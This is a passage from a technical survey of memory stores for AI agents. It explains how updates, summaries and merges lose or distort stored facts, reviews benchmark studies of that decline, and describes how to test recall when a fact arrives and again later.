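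Mem0 no longer works this way. In April 2026 the company announced that it had dropped the update and delete operations from this step because overwrites "sometimes erased key information from the original fact". A single model call now extracts facts and adds them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities and when each applied. Mem0 states in its *Platform* guide that "nothing is overwritten or deleted", and says the same of its open-source package. A May 2026 review of the open-source code, titled *Mem0*, confirmed that the function for adding memories only inserts new records.

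Under this scheme, the store would keep every fact the extractor produced from the four budget messages. The agent could still fail to pick the right one as old and new values accumulate. Mem0 uses a ranking rule called memory decay, which moves idle memories down the search results without deleting them.

The current version of Mem0 can still lose information in three ways. The extractor can leave out a detail. An application can delete records or set them to expire. And the new algorithm doesn't reprocess existing memories, so it doesn't restore facts that the old one overwrote. It's also worth checking which version a published test used, because results from before April 2026 describe the older design, and later papers may have used it too.

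A store that overwrites text may still keep the old version in a log, such as the second database that Ameur and colleagues found in mem0.

A-Mem's updates revise the descriptive fields attached to stored text, which is easy to mistake for overwriting the facts. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of notes, each containing the original text, the time, and keywords, tags and a short description written by a model. When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes and uses a model to determine whether to revise their keywords, tags and descriptions. Each revised note replaces the old one. Mao and colleagues found that, in the released code, a single model call determines whether any revision is necessary, links the notes, and returns new descriptions and tags for the similar notes.

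This process overwrites the model's earlier annotations but keeps the note's original text. After all four budget messages, A-Mem would still contain "The budget for the retreat is $8,000", even if the description beside it had changed from "current budget" to "budget before the cut". All five questions would still be answerable. However, a bad revision could make a note harder to find. A-Mem searches by an embedding of the whole note, including the annotations, so wrong tags could push a note down the results if the system recomputes the embedding after a revision.

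### Graph updates

A graph store represents people, organisations and things as nodes, and the facts that connect them as edges. Zep is a commercial memory service that uses a graph store and is built on an open-source engine called Graphiti. According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, the system first saves the incoming message or document, called an episode, and keeps it searchable. A model then extracts entities, facts and dates. It matches the entities with existing nodes, compares the facts with existing edges, and updates a summary of each entity.

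If the model recognises every change, the four messages would produce these edges:

| Fact | Added after message | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat budget is $8,000 | 1 | 2 March | 6 April |
| Head office pays for travel | 2 | 9 March | 6 April |
| User approves bookings over $500 | 2 | 9 March | – |
| Retreat budget is $6,000 | 3 | 6 April | – |
| Retreat budget covers travel | 3 | 6 April | 20 April |
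| Head office pays for travel | 4 | 20 April | – |

All five questions have answers. Even if the model had failed to work out what "the old arrangement" was, the second row and the original messages would still contain the information.

The end dates come from marking an edge as expired, a form of supersession that deletes nothing. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe how a model compares a new fact with related existing ones. If they contradict each other, the system sets the end of the old fact to the start of the new one and separately records when it made the change. Zep's *Facts* lists four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep created it, and when Zep marked it as invalid. If the user had mentioned the 6 April cut only on 10 April, the old budget would have stopped being true on 6 April, and Zep would have marked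 it as invalid on 10 April. Mem0's original graph version also marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

An application has to take these dates into account. A May 2026 code review, *Graphiti*, found that old edges stay in the database and that the basic search function applies no date filter unless the caller supplies one. A search for the retreat budget could therefore return both $8,000 and $6,000.

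Deleting an edge, by contrast, removes the fact from the graph. The episode usually remains, so an engineer could extract the fact again. *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026), a talk by Zep's founder, helps explain the less obvious effects of deleting an episode. A fact should disappear only when no remaining episode supports it. If the user deletes message 4, the $6,000 budget stays because message 3 also supports it. But Zep doesn't undo changes that a deleted episode caused. If the user deletes message 3 because it was about a different event, the $8,000 budget stays marked as out of date.

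Rewriting an entity's summary does overwrite text. According to Zep's *Summaries*, the system creates each new summary from the previous one and the new information, so it is a rolling summary inside the graph. The retreat's summary could lose the $500 limit just as the earlier rolling summary did, while the edge and the original message keep it. By default, Zep gives the model both summaries and individual facts, so a detail missing from one may still reach the model through the other. Deleting an episode doesn't change the summary of an entity that other episodes also mention, so that summary can retain information the user wanted to remove.

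Merging two entities is the hardest change to reverse. Suppose the model classifies "Finance" and "head office" as two names for the same department. The system attaches the edges of both to one node, with a new name and summary, so the graph now shows a single department that cut the budget and also pays for travel. Separating them again requires knowing which entity each edge originally belonged to, and the merged node no longer contains that information. Zep warns that a wrong merge "corrupts identity in ways that are hard to undo". When it is unclear whether two nodes represent the same thing, Zep prefers to keep them separate, since a search will often find both.

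Undoing a merge requires rereading the messages behind each edge. Chalef points out that a merged node must keep the source links of both originals, or the merge silently removes evidence. The text of the messages must also still exist. Graphiti keeps it by default, but the `store_raw_episode_content` setting can turn this off. Without the text, a wrong merge may be irreversible, and any detail the extractor left out cannot be recovered.

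### Questions to put to a store's code or documentation

Documentation can lag behind the code, so a small test is also worth running. A builder can send the four budget messages to a store, export its contents after each one, and search each export for "$8,000", "head office" and "$500". The questions below cover what this test may miss.

1. Does the system keep the original messages? For how long, and can the agent search them, or only an engineer?
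2. Which operations ask a model to write text that goes into the store, and what do their prompts ask it to keep or leave out?
3. When new text replaces old text, does the system save the old version, and where?
4. Does an update rewrite only the record it concerns, or everything in the store?
5. Does "delete" remove an item or mark it as out of date? Do expiry dates or size limits delete anything automatically?
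6. Does each fact have a date and a link to its source, and do those links survive when two records or entities merge?
7. Does the system reload standing instructions from a file after compaction, or do they depend on the summary?
8. After compaction, does the agent's context include the location of the full transcript, and can the agent open it?
9. Which version do the documentation and any published test results describe, and are the settings that preserve history on by default?

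## What repeated rewriting does to stored knowledge

The rolling summary in the retreat example lost the $500 limit after four messages. An agent that works for months may rewrite its memory hundreds of times.

If each rewrite independently keeps a given detail with probability q, the detail survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. When q is 0.99, the detail has a 90% chance of surviving 10 rewrites but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. Real rewrites aren't independent, since a model that kept a detail once may well keep it again. Still, a loss rate too small to notice in a single test can matter after many rewrites. If a system wrote one summary directly from all the original material, each detail would go through only one rewrite.

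Rewriting can also add errors. If a model writes that the user wants to approve all bookings, when she meant only large ones, the next rewrite uses that sentence as input, with nothing marking it as a mistake. The error stays until new material contradicts it or the system goes back to the original record.

### The same material in one pass or in a stream

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting itself damages memories. Their agents stored lessons about how to do tasks, not facts about a user. After a task, a model read the trajectory, the record of what the agent did, and turned it into general advice. In one condition, the model wrote its lessons from all the trajectories in a single pass. In the other, it received the same trajectories in small batches and updated the lessons after each batch. At test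 time, the prompt included the whole memory, so a failed search could not explain a wrong answer.

On ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based simulation, agents with the streamed memory scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents with the one-pass memory.

The best-known result comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out from example pairs the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They supplied the correct solutions, so no lesson came from a failed attempt, and the model updated its memory after each puzzle. By the tenth round through the same puzzles, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to 52.6%, or 10 out of 19. With a memory written in one pass, accuracy stayed at or near 100%. The paper's abstract says the model failed 54% of the puzzles, while the body says its accuracy fell to about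 54%. The body's figure is the better one to use because it fits the count of 10 out of 19.

This was a single run on puzzles chosen because the model had just solved them, so the model was likely to do somewhat worse on a second attempt anyway. Over ten repeated runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the streamed one, a gap of about 14 points instead of more than 40.

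The researchers also ran a larger test on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After the first round, the average solve rate had barely changed, but the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. This suggests that the memory helped with many puzzles but kept the model from solving a third of them, which a builder looking only at the average would miss.

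### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues read the stored lessons and identified three mechanisms.

One problem is wrong grouping, in which the model combines experiences that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked through the same 19 puzzles ten times. The puzzles came from six families, and each family had its own rule for selecting objects. The final memory contained a single lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but with the memory it looked for a frame and got none right.

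The model could tell the six families apart when it had enough time. When it could keep raw examples, it eventually stored some from every family, but only after seeing 568 examples. When it had to consolidate after every eight examples, it often merged different families.

A lesson can also lose the details that show when it applies. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing only one task, recolouring the largest object. An early version included the phrase "max size". The last version replaced this with the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no hint that the attribute was size. In ALFWorld, similar overgeneral advice about putting an object somewhere interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first.

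The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow range of problems. When the model received puzzles from only one family, its lessons became too specific to those puzzles. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

### Memories that help before they harm

Streamed memories often improve an agent's work before they damage it. In one ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful trajectories in a single pass, and GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times. A 4-billion-parameter model using the memory completed 15 of 48 tasks without it, 35 after 20 revisions and 15 again after 200. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 19 tasks without memory, 41 with the original ten lessons, which was its best result, and 22 after all 200 revisions. The final memory had 38 entries, more than the original, but 22 mentioned a desk lamp and two were identical. A stronger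 model than GPT-5-nano might have revised the lessons better.

Stronger models didn't avoid the decline altogether. The researchers gave four of them full control over their own memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and tested each on 50 ARC-AGI puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
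| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory score, contrary to the table's caption, which states that every model fell to that score or below. The falls from the peak also look worse than they are, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, and the final score would usually be lower even if the memory hadn't changed. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. It is fairer to compare the last column with the first: one model gained, one had the same score in both, and two lost ten points each.

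The same caution applies to a wider test of seven memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem and Letta. Every system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting, though LangMem with Claude Sonnet 5 showed no decline on a simulated shopping site.

Prompt length doesn't seem to cause the loss in accuracy. Padding a prompt with unrelated puzzles until it reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic search for a better solver prompt recovered much of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. But the prompt it selected included an instruction to treat the stored lesson "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the solver's own reasoning.

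### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update gives a model two chances to do harm. It can edit the old lessons, and it reads them while writing new ones, so an old mistake can shape a new lesson even if the old text stays as it was. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by streaming the same puzzles in the same order and restricting what GPT-5.4 could do or see at each update. These are the scores after 400 puzzles, with an update after each one:

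| What the writer could do | Could it see earlier lessons? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | Yes | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | Yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | Yes | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons | No | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons; the store keeps the solutions | – | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%.

Forbidding both rewriting and deletion raised accuracy by 6.8 points, to 50.0%, and hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20 points. The paper calls in-place rewriting the most damaging single step. The best support for this is that forbidding only rewriting raised accuracy by 20.8 points, to 64.0%. Accuracy was lower when deletion was also forbidden, which suggests that deletion helped, perhaps because it removed bad lessons that would otherwise have influenced new ones. The default score had a standard deviation of 6.8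 points over ten runs, so the 6.8-point gain could be chance.

Hiding earlier lessons from the model isn't a practical remedy. It no longer helped when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles. Without access to its earlier lessons, the model also wrote nearly five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed the context window. Updating less often is an easier remedy. With ordinary rewriting allowed, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0% when the model updated after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated after every one.

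The researchers attribute the remaining gap between the best lessons (70.0%) and stored solutions (76.6%) to information lost when the model first turns a solution into a lesson. But the 76.6% is for solutions stored as code. Solutions stored as prose scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best lessons, so much of the gap may come from the difference between code and prose.

### Keeping the episodes as a control

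Lessons are worth writing only if an agent does better with them than with just the experiences they came from. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an episodic-only control, which keeps a separate record of each trajectory and never combines the records. This control serves as a baseline for lessons, as plain retrieval does for facts, but its records go straight into the prompt without a search.

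On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with all the records. Three published methods for writing lessons scored between 58% and 79%, and one of them reached 85% when it also had the correct answers. On AppWorld, however, where agents operate simulated apps, a lesson-writing method beat every version of the control with two of the four models, by three and four points.

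To make these records, a model had summarised each AppWorld trajectory and turned each ALFWorld trajectory into a structured note that included some advice. The control therefore shows what an agent gains from keeping experiences separate, but not what it would gain from keeping raw logs instead of summaries.

In another test, the agent could choose whether to keep each puzzle and its solution, delete them or turn them into a lesson. It kept most of them and wrote few lessons. Nearly all the benefit came from the saved puzzles and solutions, since the lessons alone did no better than no memory. Letting the agent choose when to write a lesson was less clearly useful. In a ten-run comparison, this beat compulsory updates only at the smallest of three batch sizes.

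### From lessons to personal facts

Only some of this applies to a store of facts about a user. A lesson has to generalise from several experiences, so grouping them wrongly can ruin it. A fact such as a nut allergy usually comes from one statement and is useful without generalising. A store of separate records may also go months without rewriting an old fact. Overfitting to a narrow stream has no obvious equivalent, because nobody expects a note about one allergy to cover others.

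The other two mechanisms do have equivalents. In the retreat example, merging "Finance" with "head office" was wrong grouping, and the summary lost a condition of use when it dropped the $500 limit. The basic problem of writing from earlier output also arises whenever a system overwrites a record.

The best direct evidence on personal facts comes from Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, and it shows much smaller effects. They extracted facts from the LoCoMo conversations once and then maintained the same facts under three rules. One rule never changed a stored fact. Another changed a fact only when new information contradicted it, which led to 301 rewrites. The broadest rule also rewrote a fact whenever new information extended it, which led to 959. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and another model judged the answers:

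| Question type | No rewrites | 301 rewrites | 959 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact needed | 67.7% | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| Several facts needed | 55.7% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Dates and times | 59.5% | 62.3% | 56.7% |
| Open-ended | 52.1% | 53.1% | 50.0% |

Rewriting only on contradiction did best in every row, and rewriting most often did worst. But most of the gaps are only one to three points, and Yao and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The largest gap, 5.6 points, is on questions about dates and times, where merging an old event with a new one could easily make it unclear when each happened. The results support rewriting personal facts sparingly, and they suggest that correcting contradicted facts is slightly better than never changing them. They don't show the kind of collapse that occurred with the puzzles.

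### When the fact survives but its meaning changes

A rewrite can distort a fact by keeping it but changing what it implies. If a rewrite omits where the user works, the agent may ask her. The agent has less reason to ask if the rewrite turns her tentative statement into a definite one. A search of the store for her employer's name would count the fact as retained, because the name appears in both versions. Distortion can happen the first time a model turns a conversation into a note, and every later rewrite then starts from the distorted version.

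#### How long a fact will last

"I am working at Corvida" suggests that the job may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" sounds more settled. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026), Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues wrote pairs of statements that differed only in this way and had three models store them as notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement unchanged. The opposite change, from "works" to "is working", never occurred on its own. Eight other models showed the same one-way pattern.

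Memory products did this too. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the notes, mem0 turned 49 of 128 such statements into the settled form, Graphiti 47 of 95, and Letta 62 of 90. Mem0 also removed the words "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date. A later reader can see from the date how old the fact is, but not that the user expected it to change. Models may do this because notes usually use the plain present tense, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

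The effect on later decisions depends on the model reading the note. Panthi and colleagues gave models a request that relied on an old note and let them either act on the note or check with the user first. GLM-5.2 acted without checking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, and Kimi K2.6 showed the reverse. Two other models always checked notes that were at least a month old, and another never checked. Telling the models that write notes to preserve the tense helped some and made others worse. Also quoting the user's words in the record restored the difference between the two kinds of note for GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

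#### How certain a fact is

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied what happens when memory systems rewrite hearsay as fact. The test message was a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. Both mem0 and LangMem rewrote it as a plain statement of fact with a date, in all five phrasings tested. A control that stored each message verbatim kept the original phrasing.

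Rewriting can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In a set of constructed conversations, someone mentioned Alice's promotion early on, the conversation moved to other topics, and Alice later lost her administrator rights. When the conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both corrected their notes, and the agent granted her no improper access. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the unqualified statement that she had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted access on 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No memory store could have recorded a change that nobody mentioned to it, but the rewriting had removed the phrasing that might have prompted the agent to check.

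To isolate the effect of wording, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. A flat statement that Alice was an administrator led all five to wrongly grant access on 81% of requests. Adding "probably" cut this to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five, and neither did falsely attributing the claim to an official system of record.

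When the extraction model was told to keep the speaker's doubts, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker was certain about. But preserving the phrasing helps only if the model reading the notes takes it into account. With the word-for-word store, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted access less often, while the other four models granted it as often as they had with the rewritten notes. The scenarios were few and artificial, so the percentages don't indicate how often this happens in real use.

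#### Who said it

Suppose the assistant suggests hiring a coach for the retreat and the user never replies. If the store records "User wants to hire a coach", the assistant's suggestion is now stored as the user's decision, and an agent may later book a coach.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs of conversations to test whether models store claims the user never accepted as if they had the user's authority. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the same claim came only from the assistant or a tool, and the user never accepted it. The study combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five adapted from existing products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one unaccepted claim as if it had the user's authority.

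Over all 49 combinations, the models distorted unaccepted claims by giving them too much authority in 17.8% of cases, stored them with the right authority in 8.2%, and omitted them in the other 74.0%. The low distortion rate is misleading because when a model did store such a claim, it gave it too much authority about two thirds of the time. A builder who measures only distortion could therefore choose the model that omits the most claims. In a follow-up with one simple set of instructions, marking the claim for the model to keep sharply reduced omissions but raised the distortion rate from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who had said it and whether the user had agreed reduced distortion to 9.9%, with almost no loss of stored claims.

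When agents received notes with no indication of their source, they carried out forbidden actions in 50.3% of cases and permitted ones in 49.4%, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. Naming the source in the note's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label stating what the note's claim could authorise lowered it to 5.8%, and the rate of permitted actions rose slightly.

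In a test that ran from conversation to action, labels that a model assigned automatically cut forbidden actions from 59 in 350 cases to none. The agent still completed only 140 of the 350 permitted tasks, compared with 139 without labels, partly because the writer had left the necessary fact out of the notes for 94 of those conversations.

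## Testing recall when a fact arrives and again later

To find out when a memory system lost a fact, or whether it ever stored it, a tester has to ask about the fact as soon as the user mentions it and again later. If the tester asks only at the end, a failure to recall the user's nut allergy could mean that the system left it out of its first note in March, or that it kept the allergy through thirty updates and lost it in the next one.

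### The procedure

Online evaluation means asking questions while the input is still arriving, using only the memory state at that moment. The full test adds later repeats of the same questions:

1. Feed the store one piece of input, d_t, and wait for every update to finish, including any that run in the background.
2. Freeze the resulting memory state, M_t, so that nothing can write to it.
3. Ask the questions that have just become answerable because d_t supplied the last piece of evidence they need. Record the answers and the stored items that the search returned.
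4. Save a snapshot, which is a complete copy of the store with its indexes and any change log.
5. Unfreeze the store and feed it d_{t+1}.
6. When a fact reaches a chosen memory age, such as 10, 50 or 200 further inputs, freeze the store again and repeat the question word for word.

If the March conversation is d_10, the tester asks at M_10 what the user is allergic to, and asks again at M_20, M_60 and M_210. Suppose the answer is right at M_20 and wrong at M_60. Something went wrong during the forty inputs in between, and the tester can use the snapshots to find out when. The tester asks at M_40, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the answers are consistent, at most six questions will narrow the change to a single update.

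Facts that the user mentions only once make the best test material, because a later mention could restore a lost fact. When a fact changes, the tester has to update the answer key or put a date in the question. For example, the right answer to "What is the retreat budget?" is $8,000 until 6 April and $6,000 afterwards. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options should also come from events that have already happened. Otherwise the model can rule out an option because nothing about it is in the store.

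### Keeping the test out of the store

Many memory systems save every exchange, so a test question and its answer can become memories. *StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a week of recordings from wearable cameras cut into five-minute segments. The researchers wrote two requests for help around each of 7,760 facts from the segments. Neither request mentioned the fact, but a good response to either depended on it. After the system responded to the first request, a simulated user confirmed the response or supplied the missing fact. The system then saved this exchange and received the second request.

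These are the results for four of the eight systems, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| System | New records contained the fact | First request handled correctly | Second request handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 100% | 28.0% | 61.0% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 34.9% | 65.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.7% | 35.0% | 41.0% |
| MemOS | 68.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

Plain retrieval more than doubled its success rate on the second request because the user had often just told it the answer, not because it had become better at recalling the recordings. In 160 further trials across all eight systems, the researchers tried the second request twice from the same saved copy of the store, once with the first exchange added and once without. The systems succeeded 40.6% of the time with the exchange and 27.5% without it. A tester who lets questions and corrections into the store will therefore underestimate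 forgetting.

The first column comes from checking what each system wrote immediately after a segment, so it doesn't show whether the fact was still there a day later. The gap between the first two columns also shows that an immediate question tests more than storage, because plain retrieval had the relevant text every time and still failed most of the first requests.

### Why a test at the end errs in both directions

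End-of-history evaluation loads the whole history before asking any questions. If a question became answerable at time t and the history ends at time T, the system answers from its memory at T (M_T) instead of its memory at t (M_t), so anything that arrived in between can affect the answer.

Later input can restore a fact that the store has lost. Suppose the store drops the user's nut allergy in April and the user mentions it again in May. At the end of the year, the store contains the allergy and the system gets full marks, although any recipe it suggested in late April might have contained nuts.

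Later input can also cause wrong answers. When asked what the user could spend in March, the system may give the $6,000 figure from April, even if it would have answered correctly in March.

A test at the end also gives no credit for the time a fact was usable. If a store holds the allergy from M_10 to M_39 and overwrites it in the last update of a forty-part history, the system could have answered correctly at thirty memory states in a row, but it scores zero, the same as a system that never saved the allergy. That score accurately measures what the system can recall at the end, but not what it could recall in the months before.

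Zheng and colleagues tested whether later material was affecting answers by measuring how well its presence among the search results predicted whether an answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction, the result was 0.64 for plain retrieval and 0.68 for A-Mem. These figures don't show whether the later material helped or hurt. They may also partly reflect the questions, because a question about January has far more later material competing with it than one about November.

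### A week and a year of conversation

The same researchers built LifeDialBench to test memory for wearable devices that record conversations all day. It has two datasets. EgoMem covers seven days and is based on video that six people recorded with smart glasses. The recorded speech was too sparse and noisy to transcribe well, so a language model wrote conversations to match summaries of each ten minutes of video. LifeMem is the simulated year described earlier. A model expanded an outline of one invented man's year into months, weeks, days and finally conversations, and human reviewers corrected contradictions at each stage.

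EgoMem has 1,774 questions and LifeMem has 1,717. They are split almost evenly among four kinds: what happened at an event, a detail of it, how several events fit together, and when something happened. The researchers tested each store online after every conversation. These are the scores on the open-ended questions:

| System | EgoMem, GPT-4o-mini | EgoMem, Qwen-Plus | LifeMem, GPT-4o-mini | LifeMem, Qwen-Plus |
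|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 34.1% | 35.6% | 38.5% | 46.2% |
| A-Mem | 32.5% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 49.5% |
| MemOS | 20.0% | 32.9% | 26.2% | 39.9% |
| Mem0 | 13.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 20.2% |

The systems that kept more of the text did better. Plain retrieval and A-Mem keep the original conversations, while MemOS's summaries had 62% as many tokens as the originals and Mem0's extracted facts had 35%. Two compressed systems are too few to establish a rule, especially as they also organise and search their contents differently.

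Multiple-choice questions made the gaps look smaller. On LifeMem with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 61.0% and plain retrieval 73.6%. With four options, a model can often choose correctly from a vague note, and with no note it can still guess correctly a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions are therefore better for detecting lost details, but only with a strict judge. Zheng and colleagues told their judging model to be lenient and accept answers with minor factual differences, which could hide the small losses that consolidation tends to cause.

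Plain retrieval scored high, but its accuracy fell fastest over the simulated year. Each quarter had its own questions about recent events, so this decline doesn't measure how well old facts survived. In StreamMemBench, plain retrieval always had the relevant text, but its success on the first request also fell steadily from the early part of the stream to the late part. A builder who picks plain retrieval after a short test can expect its accuracy to fall as the store grows.

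Zheng and colleagues also asked all the questions at the end of the history. They had warned that this kind of test overestimates performance, but their own results went the other way. Across both datasets, both models, all four systems and both question formats, 31 of the 32 overall scores were lower at the end, and the other was only 0.1 points higher. These are the open-ended LifeMem scores with Qwen-Plus:

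| System | Asked as input arrived | Asked at the end | Share of the first score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 46.2% | 40.2% | 13% |
| A-Mem | 49.5% | 40.9% | 18% |
| MemOS | 39.9% | 37.9% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.2% | 25% |

Plain retrieval overwrites nothing but still lost six points, so a lower score at the end doesn't prove overwriting. By then, the search had to pick 20 results from a year of text. MemOS started with a low score but lost very little afterward, which suggests that it lost information mainly when it first wrote its summaries. Mem0 had the lowest starting score and also lost the largest share of it.

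### The answers that Mem0 lost

To test whether overwriting explained Mem0's decline, Zheng and colleagues retried the LifeMem questions that Mem0 had answered correctly online but incorrectly at the end. They restricted the final search to memories created before the date of the question and raised the number of retrieved items from 20 to 100. If the facts had still been in the store and had only been hard to find, Mem0 should have answered most of these questions correctly, but it did so for only 34.91%. The researchers conclude that Mem0 had probably overwritten the information it needed for the rest.

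This fits the way Mem0 updated its records at the time, but it isn't proof. The researchers chose these questions because the system had answered them wrongly at the end, and some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses. If a four-option question asks about a fact that was never stored, the model has a one in four chance of guessing right each time. The question joins the group when the first guess is right and the second is wrong, and a third guess still has a one in four chance of being right. A group made up entirely of such questions would score about 25% without any overwriting, so comparing 34.91% with 100% is misleading.

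The date restriction may also have made some surviving facts look lost. If an update moved a fact into a record with a later creation date, the restricted search would have skipped it. The researchers inferred the losses from the answers and did not inspect the stored records.

Inspecting those records would settle the question. For each test question, a person or a model can look in M_t for a record that supports the answer, then look for the same information, in any wording, throughout M_T:

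| Is the fact in M_t? | Is it in M_T? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An update removed it |
| Yes | Yes | The search or the answering model failed at the end |
| No | No | The first answer was a guess |

Both snapshots have to come from the same run, because a model may extract different facts from the same conversation the second time. If the store keeps a change log, a tester can also use it to find the update that lost the fact.

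### Why immediate recall isn't enough

Online scores alone would favour a store that discards information quickly. If every question is about the latest conversation, a store that deletes everything else will score at least as well as one that keeps everything, and probably better, because it has so little to search. But it will have lost the nut allergy from June. The overwritten memory in the AMBER study of web-browsing agents came close to this extreme, almost always losing a website's feedback within five steps.

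A useful report therefore gives the share of questions answered correctly on arrival and the share answered correctly at each later age. It should also give the loss rate, which covers only the facts that the system recalled correctly at first:

loss rate at age a = (facts right on arrival but wrong at age a) / (facts right on arrival)

The first question about a fact has to come before the system is likely to have overwritten it. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested medical assistants after every ten sessions, so a fact could be up to nine sessions old before it was first tested. If the first answer is wrong, such a test can't show whether the system failed to save the fact or saved it and then overwrote it. Testing every ten sessions is less work, but the interval is too long for a system that rewrites its notes after every message.

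### How far recall falls after a delay

MedMemoryBench follows 20 invented patients with chronic diseases through about 100 sessions each. Each of its 1,939 questions belongs to a single checkpoint, so the benchmark doesn't track one fact over time. However, Wang and colleagues also ran the test with about 200 unrelated sessions mixed into each patient's history. These contained general health questions and questions on behalf of relatives. This tripled the number of sessions without adding anything the answers needed. The average scores with GPT-5.1 were:

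| System | Original sessions only | With unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, embeddings | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| Plain retrieval, word matching | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Mem0 | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| MemOS | 48.2% | 41.0% |
| A-Mem | 44.8% | 29.3% |
| Letta | 51.2% | 41.6% |

Every system in the table did worse with extra input, but the facts were not always lost. A-Mem's score dropped the most, even though it is designed to keep the original text of each note. With more notes stored, a search for the patient's blood pressure may return the father's instead.

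An average can also hide errors on the facts that matter most. The researchers placed allergies, drug restrictions and similar facts at the start of each patient's history. Letta correctly answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions about five of the patients.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, followed individual facts. They tested 635 facts about 20 users at up to eight checkpoints, supplying only the sessions before each checkpoint. For each fact, they asked about its current state, its state at an earlier time and how it had changed. In the retreat example, the questions would be what the budget is now, what it was in March, and how it has changed since then. The table compares average scores at the first two checkpoints with those at the last two:

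| System | Current state | Earlier state | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, embeddings | 65.7% → 43.4% | 59.3% → 47.5% | 19.7% → 9.4% |
| HippoRAG-v2, a graph store | 69.7% → 45.4% | 67.6% → 50.9% | 33.0% → 13.4% |
| A-Mem | 55.3% → 42.0% | 47.7% → 39.3% | 15.6% → 10.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.1% → 31.5% | 37.5% → 29.7% | 9.6% → 8.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt, Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8% → 32.7% | 66.2% → 44.2% | 49.0% → 6.7% |

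Mem0's score on questions about change fell by only about 1.5 points, the smallest fall in the table, because it started so low. Ranking the systems by smallest decline would therefore put one of the weakest first. The model in the last row serves as a control because it had the whole history in its prompt, so no update could have erased anything. Its score on questions about change still fell by 42 points.

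The first and last checkpoints don't cover exactly the same facts, because the researchers could ask about a fact only after it had appeared. Anyone using this design to measure forgetting should calculate the loss rate only from facts tested at both checkpoints.

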